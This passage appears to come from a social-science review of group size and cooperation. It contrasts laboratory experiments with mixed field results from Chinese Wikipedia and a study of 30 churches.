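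Laboratory groups have the reverse limitation, because their members are usually anonymous strangers who cannot leave, split the group or choose their partners. Experiments therefore isolate the effects of group size and returns but leave out much of what people do when a group becomes too large. Field results are also mixed. Thomas and colleagues cite a natural experiment at Chinese Wikipedia in which larger groups contributed more, and a study of 30 churches in which larger groups gave less.
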